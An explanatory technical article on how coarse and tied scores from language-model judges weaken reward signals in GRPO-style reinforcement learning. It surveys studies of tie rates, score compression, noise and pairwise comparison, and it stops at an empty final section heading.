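# Coarse Scores and Tied Rewards from Language-Model Judges in Reinforcement Learning

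## How a judge's rating becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by having it write responses, scoring them, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. For many tasks the score comes from a second language model, the judge, which reads a response and returns a number. Suppose a developer samples eight answers to one prompt, and a judge scoring from 1 to 10 rates them 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 7 and 9. Six answers share a score, although they may differ considerably in accuracy or completeness. Under the standard formula, the model will learn to write more like the 9 and less like the 7, and the other six answers will not change it.

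Some tasks need no judge because a program can check the result. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a training run that used both program checks and a judge. A maths answer earned 1 if it matched the known solution and 0 if it didn't. Code had to pass test cases, and small functions checked whether a response followed explicit instructions. General chat made up about a fifth of the roughly 105,000 training prompts for the reasoning models, and for these prompts a judge, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, gave each response a score between 0 and 1.

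Essays, advice and research reports are in the same position as chat. Older automatic metrics compare a text with a reference text, but *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training models for long-form writing, notes that they often fail to capture factuality, coherence, and whether the text did what the user asked. Developers can also train a dedicated reward model on people's preferences between responses. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) objects that these models tend to overfit superficial features such as length and formatting, and that they need many comparisons to train. Developers can avoid collecting that data by prompting an existing model to act as judge.

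The simplest way to prompt a judge is to request a single number. In the baseline prompt used by Gunjal and colleagues, the judge rates the response's overall quality from 1 (very poor) to 10 (excellent) and returns the number in a JSON object. This rating is holistic, meaning that one number covers the whole response, whereas checklist-style grading combines separate verdicts on several criteria. It is also pointwise, meaning that the judge sees only one response, without its competitors.

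Longer prompts describe what each number means, but this helps less than one might hope. The ten-point prompt in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) defines a 7 as a strong response with minor issues of depth, precision or nuance, an 8 as a very good one that misses only slight refinements, and a 9 as an excellent one with negligible flaws. A judge that reads one competent answer in isolation has little basis for choosing among these scores.

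The alternative is a pairwise comparison, in which the judge reads two responses together. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, distinguish two forms, one in which the judge names the response it prefers and one in which it scores both in the same prompt. They ran every comparison in both orders because judges can favour a response for its position. Eight responses need eight pointwise ratings, but they form 28 pairs, so comparing every pair in both orders takes 56 calls to the judge.

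### From the rating to a change in the model

The model being trained, called the policy, writes a group of several responses to each prompt. *Olmo 3* used groups of eight, and Gunjal and colleagues used groups of sixteen. The training program sends each response to the judge and extracts the number from the judge's reply. This number, usually rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, is the reward.

A reward of 0.8 means little by itself, since it may be outstanding on a hard prompt and mediocre on an easy one. Training therefore works with the advantage, a number computed from the reward relative to some baseline. The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate that baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the second network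 and uses the group's own average:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i and A_i are the reward and advantage of the i-th response, and r is the list of all rewards in the group. The standard deviation, std(r), is the square root of the rewards' average squared distance from their mean.

In the opening case, the eight ratings sum to 64, so the mean is 8. Six ratings equal the mean, one is a point below it, and one is a point above. The squared distances from the mean add up to 2, so their average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5.

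| Rating | Responses | Distance from mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | +1 | +2 |
| 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | −1 | −2 |

Rescaling the ratings to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 changes nothing, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor. (Some variants, including the one in *Olmo 3*, leave out the division, and there the size of the scale does matter.)

Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive the policy update for the version of GRPO without the division. For each response, GRPO takes the direction of change in the policy's parameters that would make the response more likely, multiplies it by the response's advantage, and averages the results over the group. A positive advantage makes the response more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero contributes nothing.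 The same advantage applies to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the response, so a good paragraph gets the same credit as the filler around it. The full method also limits the size of each update and penalises drift away from a reference model, but neither feature adds information about which response was better.

Advantages within a group always sum to zero. In the opening case, the positive advantage of the response rated 9 balances the negative advantage of the one rated 7. The six responses rated 8 took as much compute to generate and judge, but their advantages are zero, so they affect the update only through the mean and the standard deviation. If the judge was wrong about the 9 and the 7, nothing else in the group corrects the error.

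### Where the number comes from

At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. At the position of the rating, most of that probability usually falls on a few digits. Software then picks one token, either the likeliest (greedy decoding) or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. Wang and colleagues point out that most earlier work with judges kept only this token and discarded the rest of the distribution.

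Suppose the judge's probabilities for two responses look like this:

| | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Response B | 35% | 55% | 10% |

Greedy decoding gives both A and B an 8, so the reported scores don't show that the judge leans towards A. A probability-weighted score, which averages the possible ratings weighted by their probabilities, would be 8.25 for A and 7.75 for B.

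If the ratings are drawn at random instead, A beats B about 51% of the time, the two still tie 37% of the time, and B wins the remaining 12%. Random draws break many ties, mostly in the direction the judge leans, but they also cause some reversals that greedy decoding never would. Many prompts, including the one that *Olmo 3* reproduces, ask for a short explanation before the score, so the rating probabilities depend on that explanation and can shift with its wording.

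### Counting ties

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines two measures of how finely a judge's rewards separate the responses in a group. The tie rate is the share of response pairs within a group that have identical rewards, averaged over groups. The second measure counts uniform groups, in which every response has the same reward. The paper's judges do checklist-style grading, but both definitions work for any kind of reward.

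Their example is a group of eight responses, six with a reward of 0.8, one with 0.6 and one with 0. Eight responses form 28 pairs, and the six at 0.8 form 15 tied pairs, so the tie rate is 15/28, or 53.6%. The group is not uniform, because two responses have different rewards from the other six.

The opening case has the same tie rate, but the two groups affect the policy quite differently. In the group from Zhang and colleagues, the mean is 0.675, and the formula gives each of the six tied responses an advantage of about +0.47. The response at 0.6 gets −0.28, and the one at 0 gets −2.56. Tied responses therefore get the same advantage as each other, but it isn't always zero. Training on this group pushes the policy away from whatever earned the 0, but doesn't favor any of the six good responses over the others.

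A group provides no training signal only when all its responses receive the same reward. Every reward then equals the mean, so every distance from the mean is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so the training code has to set the advantages to zero or discard the group. *Olmo 3* discards such groups and samples more prompts to refill the batch.

Ties are normal with automatic checks, since two correct maths answers both earn 1. Judges must also produce some ties when there are more responses than possible scores. If a judge rates sixteen responses on a ten-point scale, at least 6 of the 120 pairs (5%) must tie. A judge that used all ten scores equally often, regardless of the response, would tie about 10% of pairs. Real judges tie far more often than that because they use only part of the scale. Score resolution, the smallest difference in quality that the scores can register, therefore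 depends on the values a judge uses in practice as well as those the prompt offers.

Ties matter less for best-of-N selection, which uses the same ratings without any training. A model writes N responses to a prompt, and the software keeps the one the judge scores highest, so only a tie for first place does harm. In the opening case, the 9 wins however many 8s there are. In the other group, six responses share the top score, and the choice among them is random. Zhang and colleagues, again using checklist-style judges, found that best-of-N selection raised their mean test score over a single response by 7.8 points with four candidates and by 17.2 points with forty.

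### Ties, compression and noise

Judge scores can have three separate faults that are often confused with one another. A tie occurs when two responses get the same score. Score compression is the bunching of scores in a narrow part of the scale, usually near the top. Noise is variation unrelated to quality, most visibly when the same response gets an 8 on one run and a 7 on the next. Girrbach and colleagues measured this run-to-run instability separately from compression and ties, and found all three in the judges they tested.

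Each can occur without the others. Scores of 8.1, 8.2 and so on up to 8.8 are badly compressed, but no two are equal. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, they yield the same advantages as the scores 1 to 8. A judge that picked whole numbers from 1 to 10 at random would show no compression and tie only a tenth of its pairs, but its scores would be worthless. Greedy decoding removes the random draw from the rating, so in principle a judge gives the same input the same score every time, but it can still give an 8 to nearly everything or repeat the same mistake on every run.

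Compression makes ties more common and noise more damaging. On a whole-number scale, a judge that stays between 7 and 9 has only three values for eight responses, so some must tie. If two responses differ in quality by half a point and each rating varies by a full point, their order is largely random, and dividing by a small standard deviation turns random differences into large advantages. Sampling ratings from the judge's probabilities lowers the tie rate, but partly by adding noise, so a lower tie rate does not by itself show that a judge has become better at telling responses apart.

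## How judge scores bunch together and how often they tie

Girrbach and colleagues measured ties in holistic ratings on 5,000 prompts from the Tülu preference mixture, which pairs each prompt with a preferred and a rejected response. The judges were twelve open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, including three trained specifically for judging. Each judge rated every response ten times on a 1–5 scale and ten times on a 1–10 scale, scoring each response on its own, at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, and a temperature of 0 means greedy decoding.

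On the ten-point scale, preferred responses often averaged above 8. Rejected responses scored only slightly lower, and two of the largest judges, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene 70B, gave them an average between 7 and 8. Girrbach and colleagues think judges default to generous scores because most responses look strong in isolation, but many of the responses may have been good. We can't tell from the averages which explanation is right, because nobody knows what the scores should have been.

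### Tie rates on a five-point scale

Girrbach and colleagues report strict and lenient agreement for each judge, and the difference between the two is the tie rate. Strict agreement is the share of pairs in which the judge gave a higher score to the response that GPT-4 preferred. Lenient agreement also counts ties. For Llama 70B on the 1–5 scale, the tie rate is 92.6 − 50.1 = 42.5%. In the remaining 7.4% of pairs, the judge gave a higher score to the response that GPT-4 rejected.

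| Judge (1–5 scale) | Preferred response higher | Tie | Rejected response higher | Agreement with GPT-4 when scores differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% | 87% |
| Selene 70B | 50.0% | 43.8% | 6.2% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 35.7% | 51.8% | 12.5% | 74% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% | 55% |
| Phi-4 14B | 29.4% | 62.2% | 8.4% | 78% |
| Llama 8B | 32.5% | 42.8% | 24.7% | 57% |

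Eight of the twelve judges tied more than half of the pairs, and none tied fewer than 42%. A judge that used all five scores equally often, regardless of the response, would tie only 20%. These pairs should be fairly easy to tell apart, since GPT-4 had found a winner in each. Responses that one policy writes to the same prompt are probably more alike, so groups in GRPO training may well contain more ties.

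Newer judges show a similar pattern. In *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026), three judges scored 15,406 responses to 4,000 prompts, nearly four per prompt. The judges were DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.5 9B and Nemotron 3 Nano 30B, all with greedy decoding. On a 1–5 scale, two or more responses shared the top score for 60–66% of prompts, so best-of-N selection would have had to choose among them at random.

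In the same study, pairs drawn from the whole pool tied much less often, only 24–30% of the time. Most of those pairs combine responses to different prompts. Responses to the same prompt share its difficulty and often have similar content, so their scores tend to be closer. A tie rate measured across a whole dataset can therefore make a judge look better at telling responses apart than it is within a group, where GRPO compares them.

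### How repeatable the ratings are

Girrbach and colleagues checked how often a single rating of a response matched the most frequent of its ten ratings. The rate was 70–80% for the most consistent judges, such as Qwen2.5 70B and Selene 70B, but only 40–50% for others, including Llama 8B and the specialised judge Prometheus 7B.

This instability may explain why Llama 8B tied no more often than Llama 70B. Suppose two responses are equally good, and a steady judge scores each independently, giving a 4 with 75% probability and a 5 with 25%. The two scores will tie 62.5% of the time. If a less steady judge spreads its ratings over four scores, with probabilities of 45%, 30%, 20% and 5%, they will tie only 33.5% of the time. The additional differences are noise, since the responses are equally good. Llama 8B's results fit this account. When its scores differed, they agreed with GPT-4 only 57%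 of the time, little better than chance.

Similar instability appeared in older and stronger models. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 rate the same news summaries repeatedly. They measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. GPT-4's repeated ratings were less consistent (0.587) than ratings from different human experts (0.659).

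Greedy decoding removes much of this noise, but usually not all of it. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had eleven judges grade Portuguese exam essays several times at temperature 0.7 and again at 0. The lower temperature removed between 38% and 100% of the run-to-run variance, depending on the judge, and only one judge became perfectly repeatable. (These grades were sums of five criterion scores, so they aren't holistic ratings, but the same randomness affects both.)

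### Where the scores bunch

Comparing a judge's scores with human ratings can show whether high scores are inflated. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) with human ratings, from 0 to 3, of how relevant a passage is to a search query. The models scored 45–67% of passages above the human rating and 5–12% below it. They rarely gave an irrelevant passage the top score but often called it somewhat or highly relevant, so the inflation came more from avoiding the lowest score than from overusing the highest.

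In other cases, scores do cluster near the top of the scale. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), a study of research-level mathematics, had several models score candidate solutions from 1 to 10. Two Qwen3 judges gave mostly scores near 10, the 235-billion-parameter model more so than the 30-billion-parameter one. Two judges from OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS family spread their scores over much of the scale. All four scored the same solutions, so the quality of the solutions alone can't explain the cluster near 10.

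Some judges are harsh instead. Sunkavalli also compared eleven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, with trained human raters on four sets of English school essays. Every judge's holistic scores averaged below the humans' on every set, by 1% to 42% of the scale. A uniformly harsh or generous judge does no harm in GRPO, because subtracting the group's mean removes the shift. Generosity becomes a problem when it pushes responses of different quality to the top of the scale, where they tie.

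Models that grade essays also tend to bunch their scores around the middle. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) had 18 models grade 1,000 essays without seeing any graded examples. Of the models' scores, 97% were 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of the human scores, and the median model's spread was 0.62 times the human spread. Even if a model used those three scores equally often, two essays picked at random would tie at least 31% of the time. Kimi K2.6 bunched its scores like the other models, but its average was only 0.01 points below the human average, so comparing averages would not have revealed the problem.

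Some of this apparent compression may come from noise in the human scores. Noise widens the human spread, and an essay that one person overrated will probably get a lower score from any other grader, human or machine. Sunkavalli controlled for this by sorting essays by one human rater's scores and comparing the judges with a second rater. On two of the four essay sets, all eleven judges were still harsher on strong essays than on weak ones, which narrowed the gap between them. The third set showed no such effect, and on the fourth, made up of long narrative essays, most judges widened the gap. Compression towards the middle is common in essay grading, but it depends on the essays and the scoring guide.

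Judges also tend towards middle scores when they rate separate criteria instead of giving one holistic score. In *MAGIC* (Jordan, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a small model, Gemma 3 12B, scored 48 graduate admissions essays on five traits such as organisation and grammar. Its scores clustered near the middle, while human scores covered more of the range. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), human raters gave levels 4 and 5, the top of the scale, in 25.4% of their trait ratings. None of the five judges in one comparison gave those levels in more than 9.3% of its ratings for any trait.

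Scores can also collect at both ends. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, gave judges 2,046 short descriptions of how a simulated lunar lander's flight continued from a given moment, and asked for a score from 0 to 10. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave 274 of them a 0 and 731 a 9, so two scores covered about half of the descriptions. Among descriptions that started from the same moment, half of the pairs tied. The scores have a large standard deviation, so a developer who checked only their spread would miss the ties.

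### Round numbers on long scales

A 0–100 scale offers many more values, but judges tend to use it in steps of five or ten. In *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, Kocmi and Federmann (2023) asked GPT-4 to score translations against a human reference. Their prompt described the scale as continuous, but almost 99% of the scores were multiples of five. 53.3% of the scores were 95, and another 21.3% were 90. At these frequencies, two translations picked at random would tie about a third of the time.

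Translations of the same sentence tied more often. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using the same scoring method, tied 47–70% of such pairs, depending on the model and the languages. Two dedicated scoring models that output decimals tied fewer than 2%. These models would also tie identical translations, so such translations can explain only a few of the GPT ties. Many of the GPT ties may have been correct, however. Human experts, who scored translations by counting errors, tied 42–53% of the pairs, mostly because neither translation contained an error.

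The next year, Stureborg and colleagues collected 64,000 GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ratings of summaries on a 1–100 scale. Most fell between 70 and 100, and the models rarely gave scores from 1 to 60. Scores of 90 and 95 were far more common than neighbours such as 92. They point out that school grading often neglects the same low range, but leave open how the models came to favour round numbers. In *CBEval* (2024), a model that graded 1,000 student essays from 1 to 100 also favoured multiples of five, but its most common score was 65.

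Judges from 2026 still concentrate their scores on a few values. The three judges that Gondara and colleagues tested used only 33 to 37 of the 101 values on a 0–100 scale. Multiples of five made up 74.7% of Nemotron's scores, 95.9% of Qwen's and 99.6% of DeepSeek's. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports that GPT-5 used about 20 values on the same scale.

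### Whether stronger judges tie less

Several of these studies tested a weaker and a stronger judge from the same family on the same material, and the stronger judge did not consistently produce fewer ties.

| Study and material | Weaker judge | Tie rate | Stronger judge | Tie rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girrbach and colleagues, chat, 1–5 | Llama 8B | 42.8% | Llama 70B | 42.5% |
| Girrbach and colleagues, chat, 1–5 | Selene 8B | 58.9% | Selene 70B | 43.8% |
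| Girrbach and colleagues, chat, 1–5 | Qwen3 14B | 47.1% | Qwen3 32B | 51.4% |
| Deutsch and colleagues, English to German | GPT-3.5 | 60.3% | GPT-4 | 69.6% |
| Deutsch and colleagues, Chinese to English | GPT-3.5 | 56.6% | GPT-4 | 46.9% |
| Deutsch and colleagues, English to Russian | GPT-3.5 | 50.9% | GPT-4 | 60.1% |
| Yu, lander descriptions, 0–10 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47% | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% |

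The stronger judge tied less in three of the seven comparisons, one of them by only 0.3 points, and more in the other four. Noise may be part of the reason, since a weaker judge can break ties by chance. The stronger judge was sometimes better when it didn't tie. Among the pairs each judge scored differently, Llama 70B agreed with GPT-4 87% of the time and Llama 8B 57%. The larger Selene model had a similar lead over the smaller one, at 89% to 57%, but the two Qwen3 models were almost equal.

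How often scores tie seems to depend more on the format the prompt asks for than on which model is the judge. Gondara and colleagues tested three judges with five formats: a yes/no verdict, a 1–5 rating, a 0–100 rating and two kinds of comparison. The format accounted for 97% of the variation in tie rates and the judge for 0.4%. Much of the format's effect is arithmetic, because a yes/no verdict has to tie at least half of all pairs. After subtracting the minimum tie rate that each format forces, the format's share falls to 54%, and another 41% comes mostly from how particular judges use particular formats. There is still little evidence that some judges tie less than others regardless of format, although three judges are too few to rule this out.

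In one case, Yu found that the stronger judge could distinguish outcomes better than its scores suggested. When the judges ranked several lander descriptions together, Gemini 3.5 Flash ordered 65.7% of pairs correctly and Flash-Lite 64.3%, counting each tie as half. When they scored each description separately, Flash fell to 55.3% and Flash-Lite to 57.1%. Yu attributes Flash's drop to its polarised scores.

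Much of this evidence comes from small or older models. The judges in the relevance study had at most 8 billion parameters, the translation results date from 2023, and most of the models that Girrbach and colleagues tested came out in 2024 or early 2025. Two of the newer judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, are fast, cheap models rather than their developers' strongest. The strongest models of late 2026 may tie less often, but the comparisons within model families give no reason to assume so.

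## Whether tied responses are really equal in quality

When a judge gives two responses an 8, they may be equally good, and the tie then does no harm because there is no reason for training to favour either. If one is better, the judge may be unable to detect the difference, in which case the developer needs a better judge. The judge may also detect the difference but still give both an 8, and then asking it in a different way may be enough.

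### How unequal responses get the same score

Samejima published the graded response model in 1969 to describe test answers marked in ordered grades. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, apply it to language-model judges. In this model, the judge forms a continuous impression of a response, equal to its quality plus some random noise. The range of possible impressions is cut into bands, one for each score, and the judge reports the score whose band contains its impression. The probability that a response scores k or higher is

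P(score at least k | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k)))

Here θ is the quality of the response, scaled so that responses have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The threshold β_k is the lowest impression that earns a score of k, so an 8 means an impression of at least β_8 but below β_9. A response whose quality is exactly β_k has a 50% chance of scoring k or higher. The discrimination, α, measures how closely impressions follow quality. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.8/α, so a high α means little noise. The probability of scoring exactly k is the probability of scoring at least k minus the probability of scoring at least k + 1.

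Suppose a judge gives only 7s, 8s and 9s, with β_8 at 0 and β_9 at 2. Response A has a quality of 0.5, better than 69% of responses if quality follows a standard normal distribution. Response B has a quality of 1.5, better than 93%. With α = 4, A has an 88.1% chance of at least an 8 and a 0.2% chance of a 9, so it gets an 8 about 87.8% of the time. B also gets an 8 about 87.8% of the time, and most of its other ratings are 9s. The table shows how often A and B tie at different levels of discrimination.

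| Discrimination (α) | Tie | B scores higher | A scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.1% | 47.5% | 19.4% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 22.4% | 0.4% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

A more precise judge ties these two responses more often, because both qualities lie in the same band and noise is less likely to push an impression out of it. This may be one reason stronger judges don't reliably tie less. Adding a threshold would help more than extra precision. With α = 4, splitting the band for a score of 8 at its midpoint would cut the tie rate to 18%, and B would score higher 80% of the time.

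A judge that leaves part of the scale unused has fewer thresholds between scores. In an example from Choi and colleagues, a judge that uses only 3, 4 and 5 on a five-point scale has two thresholds instead of four.

We can't tell from the model which explanation applies to a particular tie. Choi and colleagues estimate the model's parameters from a judge's ratings of the same responses under four versions of the prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. They assume that a response has the same quality under all four, so the estimate of quality includes any mistake the judge makes under every version. Checking whether tied responses are equal in quality requires another measure of quality.

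### Checking ties against reference scores

Landesberg used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models. Each prompt had four responses: two from Llama 3.3 70B, one from the same model with a different system prompt, and one from the larger Llama 3.1 405B. Every response had a judge's score from 0 to 100 and a separate reference score. Among pairs of responses to the same prompt, 66.5% had equal judge scores, but only 16.1% had equal reference scores. So at least three-quarters of the judge's ties were between responses with different reference scores.

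It matters where the two sets of scores came from, and the sources disagree. Landesberg names GPT-5, at temperature 0, as the judge and doesn't say where the reference scores came from. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes what appears to be the same dataset, with the same models and almost the same number of prompts. There the reference scores come from GPT-5 and the judge is GPT-4.1-nano, a much cheaper model. The paper adds that GPT-5 could not run at temperature 0 at the time. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026), which reanalysed a small public sample of the data, also gives GPT-4.1-nano as the judge and GPT-5 as the source of the reference scores.

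The results also look more like GPT-4.1-nano's. Landesberg separately compared that model's scores with GPT-5.2's and found a correlation of 0.49 over all responses and 0.29 within prompts. The main benchmark's correlations are almost the same, at 0.47 and 0.27. The main judge was therefore probably GPT-4.1-nano, and the finding reported for GPT-5, that it used only about 20 values on a 0–100 scale, probably describes GPT-4.1-nano.

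If so, this benchmark measures a judge's agreement with GPT-5, not with people. GPT-5 also scored each response only once, at temperature 1, so some of the differences between its scores are noise. Two equally good responses could easily get different reference scores, so more than 16.1% of the pairs may have been equal in quality.

Sood's reanalysis suggests that the ties partly reflect how similar the responses are, though the samples are small. The judge tied 12 of 14 pairs in which both responses came from the same model and prompt, 9 of 15 in which the system prompts differed, and only 2 of 20 in which one response was deliberately bad.

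The judge also gave exactly 85 out of 100 to 61% of the 480 responses in the public sample. Even if it had assigned scores at random in the same proportions, at least 37% of pairs would have tied.

### Why agreement across prompts did not help selection

Across all responses in the benchmark, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. When Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from its scores, the correlation fell to 0.27.

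The difference arises because some prompts are easier than others. If one prompt asks for a simple definition and another for an obscure fact, all four answers to the first may be good and all four to the second bad. A judge that scores the first four high and the second four low can agree well with the reference overall, even if it cannot pick out the best answer to either prompt. Differences between prompts made up 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% in the judge's. These shares imply that agreement within prompts contributed only about 0.06 of the 0.47.

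The judge also understated the differences it did detect. When a response's reference score was 10 points above the average for its prompt, the judge's score was on average only 1.8 points above.

Landesberg then used the judge for best-of-N selection, with ties broken at random. The judge picked the best response for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for random choice. Its choices improved the average reference score over random choice by 21.0% as much as always picking the best response would have.

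Landesberg shows that with normally distributed scores and no ties, this percentage would equal the within-prompt correlation, or 27% here. Ties could reduce the percentage by more than the 6-point shortfall, because giving different responses the same score also lowers the correlation itself.

This study measured the 21% in selection, without any training, so it does not estimate how much a policy would learn from these scores. GRPO depends on the same differences within prompts, because it subtracts the group's mean reward. But selection makes a single choice for each prompt, while training combines the results of many groups, so some of the judge's random errors can cancel out.

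In a small pilot that more closely resembled the groups GRPO uses, Llama 3.3 70B wrote four responses to each of 24 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini judged them, and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference scores. The judge tied 69.4% of pairs, and its choices achieved only 2.2% of the possible improvement. The 2.2% figure is very uncertain because there were so few prompts, but the tie rate fits the expectation that responses from one policy are hard to tell apart.

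Landesberg also tested five other judges on 500 of the benchmark's prompts.

| Judge | Pairs tied | Correct order when scores differed | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24.8% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.7% | 77.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 57.8% | 74.8% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.2% | 66.4% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.7% | 60.4% | 18.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B gave tied scores almost equally often, but Claude's scores were more than twice as useful for selecting responses. GPT-5.2 tied far fewer pairs than the others, which suggests that at least some stronger models make finer distinctions on a long scale. If the reference scores are GPT-5's, some of GPT-5.2's lead in selection may come from preferences the two models share because they belong to the same family.

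### Comparing the tied responses directly

A judge that can tell two tied responses apart should usually pick the better one when it sees them together, while a judge that can't should be right about half the time. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs, using a prompt that asked which response was better and allowed a tie only if the two were truly indistinguishable.

| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
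|---|---|---|
| Pairs tied | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Correct when not tied | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Correct, counting each tie as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Share of possible improvement | 21.1% | 61.2% |

These results include 500 easy pairs in which one response was deliberately bad. The results are more telling for the 3,662 pairs that tied when the judge scored each response separately, even though their reference scores differed. When the judge compared the two responses directly, it chose one in 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy rose from 66.3% when the difference in reference scores was small to 94.1% when it was large.

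A judge that could identify the better response in 57% of these pairs and chose at random in the rest would also be right 78.5% of the time. By the same calculation, it could identify the better response in about a third of the pairs with small differences and 88% of those with large ones. On this interpretation, most ties between clearly unequal responses came from how the judge reported its assessment, while many ties between similar responses came from an inability to tell them apart.

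Uncertainty about which model was the judge weakens this conclusion. Landesberg says that GPT-5 produced both the separate scores and the comparisons. If GPT-4.1-nano produced the separate scores and GPT-5 only the comparisons, then the comparisons came from a stronger model, and the test measured GPT-5's agreement with its own earlier scores. Some of the improvement would then not be due to comparing responses.

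Other studies, including Yu's experiment with lunar-lander descriptions, show the same effect with less doubt about the judge. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) tested judges that rate recorded speech. One of them, UniSRM, gave 84–86% of recordings the same score after the researchers added silence, but when it compared the two versions, it preferred the one with added silence only 6.9% of the time. UniSRM could detect the silence, but its whole-number scores rarely reflected it.

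A judge can detect differences between responses that have nothing to do with quality. In the same speech study, another judge, SQ-LLM, gave recordings the same scores after the researchers made them louder, but in direct comparisons it preferred the louder version 59% of the time. Using such comparisons to break ties could teach a policy to speak louder.

A judge's choice of a winner is also not evidence that one response is better. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini scored pairs of responses on a ten-point scale and also compared them directly. The average scores of the two sets of responses did not differ significantly. The judges still picked winners, but on many questions where the scores were nearly equal, their choice often changed when they repeated the comparison. The evidence in Landesberg's test is therefore the 78.5%, since the 97.9% means little by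 itself.

Sometimes a tie is the right answer. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) includes pairs with the same content but different presentation, where the judge should declare a tie. On pairs with a moderate difference in quality, it counts a tie as lost resolution. In Landesberg's data, about 520 of the pairs that tied on separate scores also had equal reference scores. The comparison judge can have declared at most about 200 of these ties, so it chose a side in at least about 320.

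Even when a judge compares two responses accurately, it may not have detected the difference when scoring them separately, because seeing two answers together can reveal an error or omission that is easy to miss in either one alone. In the speech study, comparisons and separate scores were only weakly correlated for recordings that differed in how rich their content was (0.14 for Gemini 3.1 and about 0.10 for SQ-LLM). The judge's token probabilities are a more direct test of whether it detected a difference, because they come from the same rating that produced the tie.

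### Whether finer scores would have helped

Landesberg argues that coarse scores are only part of the problem, but the test cited as evidence can't show how much harm they do. Rounding the judge's scores on 3,741 of the prompts into 20 bins barely changed the tie rate (65.1% to 65.2%) and left the scores just as useful for selection. But the judge already used only about 20 values, so the rounding had almost nothing to merge.

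Three other datasets have the same problem, with tie rates that stayed at 37.0%, 19.4% and 31.7% after rounding. The judges prefer multiples of five, so they use little more than 21 values between 0 and 100. A useful test would have needed scores that were either finer than the judge normally gives or much coarser.

In Landesberg's simulation, a judge with continuous scores achieved 57.6% of the possible improvement. This fell to 54.9% with 20 bins, 51.1% with ten and 40.8% with five. Twenty values would therefore work nearly as well as continuous scores if a judge spread its scores well across them. A judge that gives 61% of responses the same score may lose far more than the 20-bin result suggests.

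The claim is probably still correct for other reasons. When the judge in the main benchmark gave two responses different scores, it ordered them correctly only 67.6% of the time. Finer scores would not fix those mistakes. Direct comparisons also missed much of the possible improvement, and they did worse than separate scores in a stricter test with a fixed budget.

Landesberg reports that the top-scoring response shared its score with at least one other for 99% of prompts, a figure that calls for caution. Landesberg says this is expected with four responses and 20 values. But if a judge used the 20 values equally often and scored each response independently, the top score would be shared only about 10% of the time. A much higher rate is possible when most scores are 85, but it doesn't follow from the number of values.

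The 66.5% tie rate for pairs is safer to use than the 99% figure, which comes from a subsample of 500 prompts. The judge reportedly picked the best response on 48.4% of those prompts. Breaking a tie at random between two or more responses finds a single best one at most half the time, so reaching 48.4% would require nearly every tie to involve just two responses, one of them the best. The paper also reports separate results for nine groups of prompts in which one response had the highest score outright, but a 99% tie rate would leave only about 50 such prompts in the whole benchmark.

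## What ties and narrow score ranges do to advantage estimates

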